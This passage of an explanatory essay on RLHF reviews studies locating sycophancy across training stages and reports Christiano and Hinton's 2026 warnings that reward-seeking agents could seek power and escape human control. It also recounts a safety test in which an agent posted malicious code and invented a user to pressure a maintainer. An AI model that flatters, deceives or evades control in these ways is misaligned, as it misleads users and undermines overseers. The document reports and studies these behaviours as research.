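Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others, by at most 5.8 points. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects, adding more than 25 points to every model's score in the last test. The biggest rise after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's score for agreeing with opinions after training with verifiable rewards.

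Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame for flattery than people's preferences. Their evidence is good for these three models, but it doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because none of the three was trained on preferences using a reward model and reinforcement learning. Flattery could also have entered the supervised examples from older chat models. Small developers often fine-tune on answers written by such models, as Zephyr's did, so one model could imitate a habit that another had learned through RLHF.

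Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted only changed answers. A change depends both on how strongly the user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. They measured these separately in 13 versions of open models:

gap = ln(p(own answer) / p(suggested answer))

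push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and another answer 10%, a gap of 2.08 in log probability. After a user suggests the other answer, the probabilities become 50% and 40%. The suggestion has narrowed the gap by 1.86, to 0.22, but the model still gives the same answer. If a second model started at 60% and 20%, its gap would be only 1.10, so the same shift would change its answer. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

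Using this measure, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training abandoned its answer more often than its base model did, including versions with only supervised fine-tuning.

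That last result conflicts with the high base-model scores in the first three rows of the table. Differences between the tests may explain this. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with arguments and citations, and judged free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a single short objection. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which giving in grew mainly during preference training, so the role of preference training remains unclear.

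Preference training probably did not create models' tendency to flatter, and it slightly reduced that tendency in some models.

### What Christiano and Hinton said in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. That November he gave a series of public lectures in Toronto, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that the two men described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They argued that rewarding an AI for getting a high score doesn't teach it to want to help. Hinton said that getting an AI to produce answers people like is "not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

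Though harsh, the remark is consistent with Christiano's 2023 essay, which defended RLHF only as a first step. But he had come to see the danger as much more urgent. He told the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

Christiano's main worry extends beyond RLHF. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and escape human control. This concern applies at least as much to automatic rewards as to human preferences. One of his examples in Toronto was a safety test in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then invented a user to help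 persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. The agent was trying to complete a task, and nobody had rated how appealing its answers were.

The harder research that RLHF was meant to make possible has not yet produced a solution. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days after the lectures, Christiano says he thinks better grading and fixes for reward exploitation will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. This doesn't prove that the early work was a mistake, since without it researchers might have been in the same position with less experience.

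Other researchers share this worry about the future but are more satisfied with the present. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. On this view, the safety benefit was real but offered little protection against the danger from later models.

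### The benefit that people could see

Rogers's account of preventive innovations helps explain this uneven record. Such innovations spread slowly because their benefits are delayed and invisible, and only some of RLHF's benefits were of this kind.

| Benefit | Who notices it, and when | Where it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answers that follow instructions | Users, immediately | Almost all chat developers |
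| Refusal of plainly harmful requests | The company, when hostile users or reporters test the model | Large developers such as Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek |
| Accuracy that judges can't easily check | Often nobody, until an error causes harm | Mainly mathematics and programming, through automatic checks |
| Better supervision of work too hard for people to judge | Mostly future developers and the public | Mainly research |

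Refusals are a partial exception to Rogers's pattern. They prevent harm, but a company that neglects them can be embarrassed within days, as Microsoft was by Bing's chatbot. Large developers therefore had an immediate reason to pay for safety data, even though users sometimes disliked the results. A small team that released a model for others to download had less to lose.

Supervising difficult work had no such advantage. Christiano had wanted AI assistants to help human judges assess work beyond their own abilities. But AI judges that replaced people spread widely after 2023, largely because they cost less. Some of the same techniques may serve both purposes, but a cheap AI judge that is as good as a hurried human labeler doesn't solve the problem of judging work that neither can understand.

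OpenAI's handling of sycophancy shows how a preventive measure can spread once the harm becomes visible. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but neither the discussions nor the research had become part of its release process. Within a week of the public failure, it was adding a sycophancy test and had promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when trial users liked the model.
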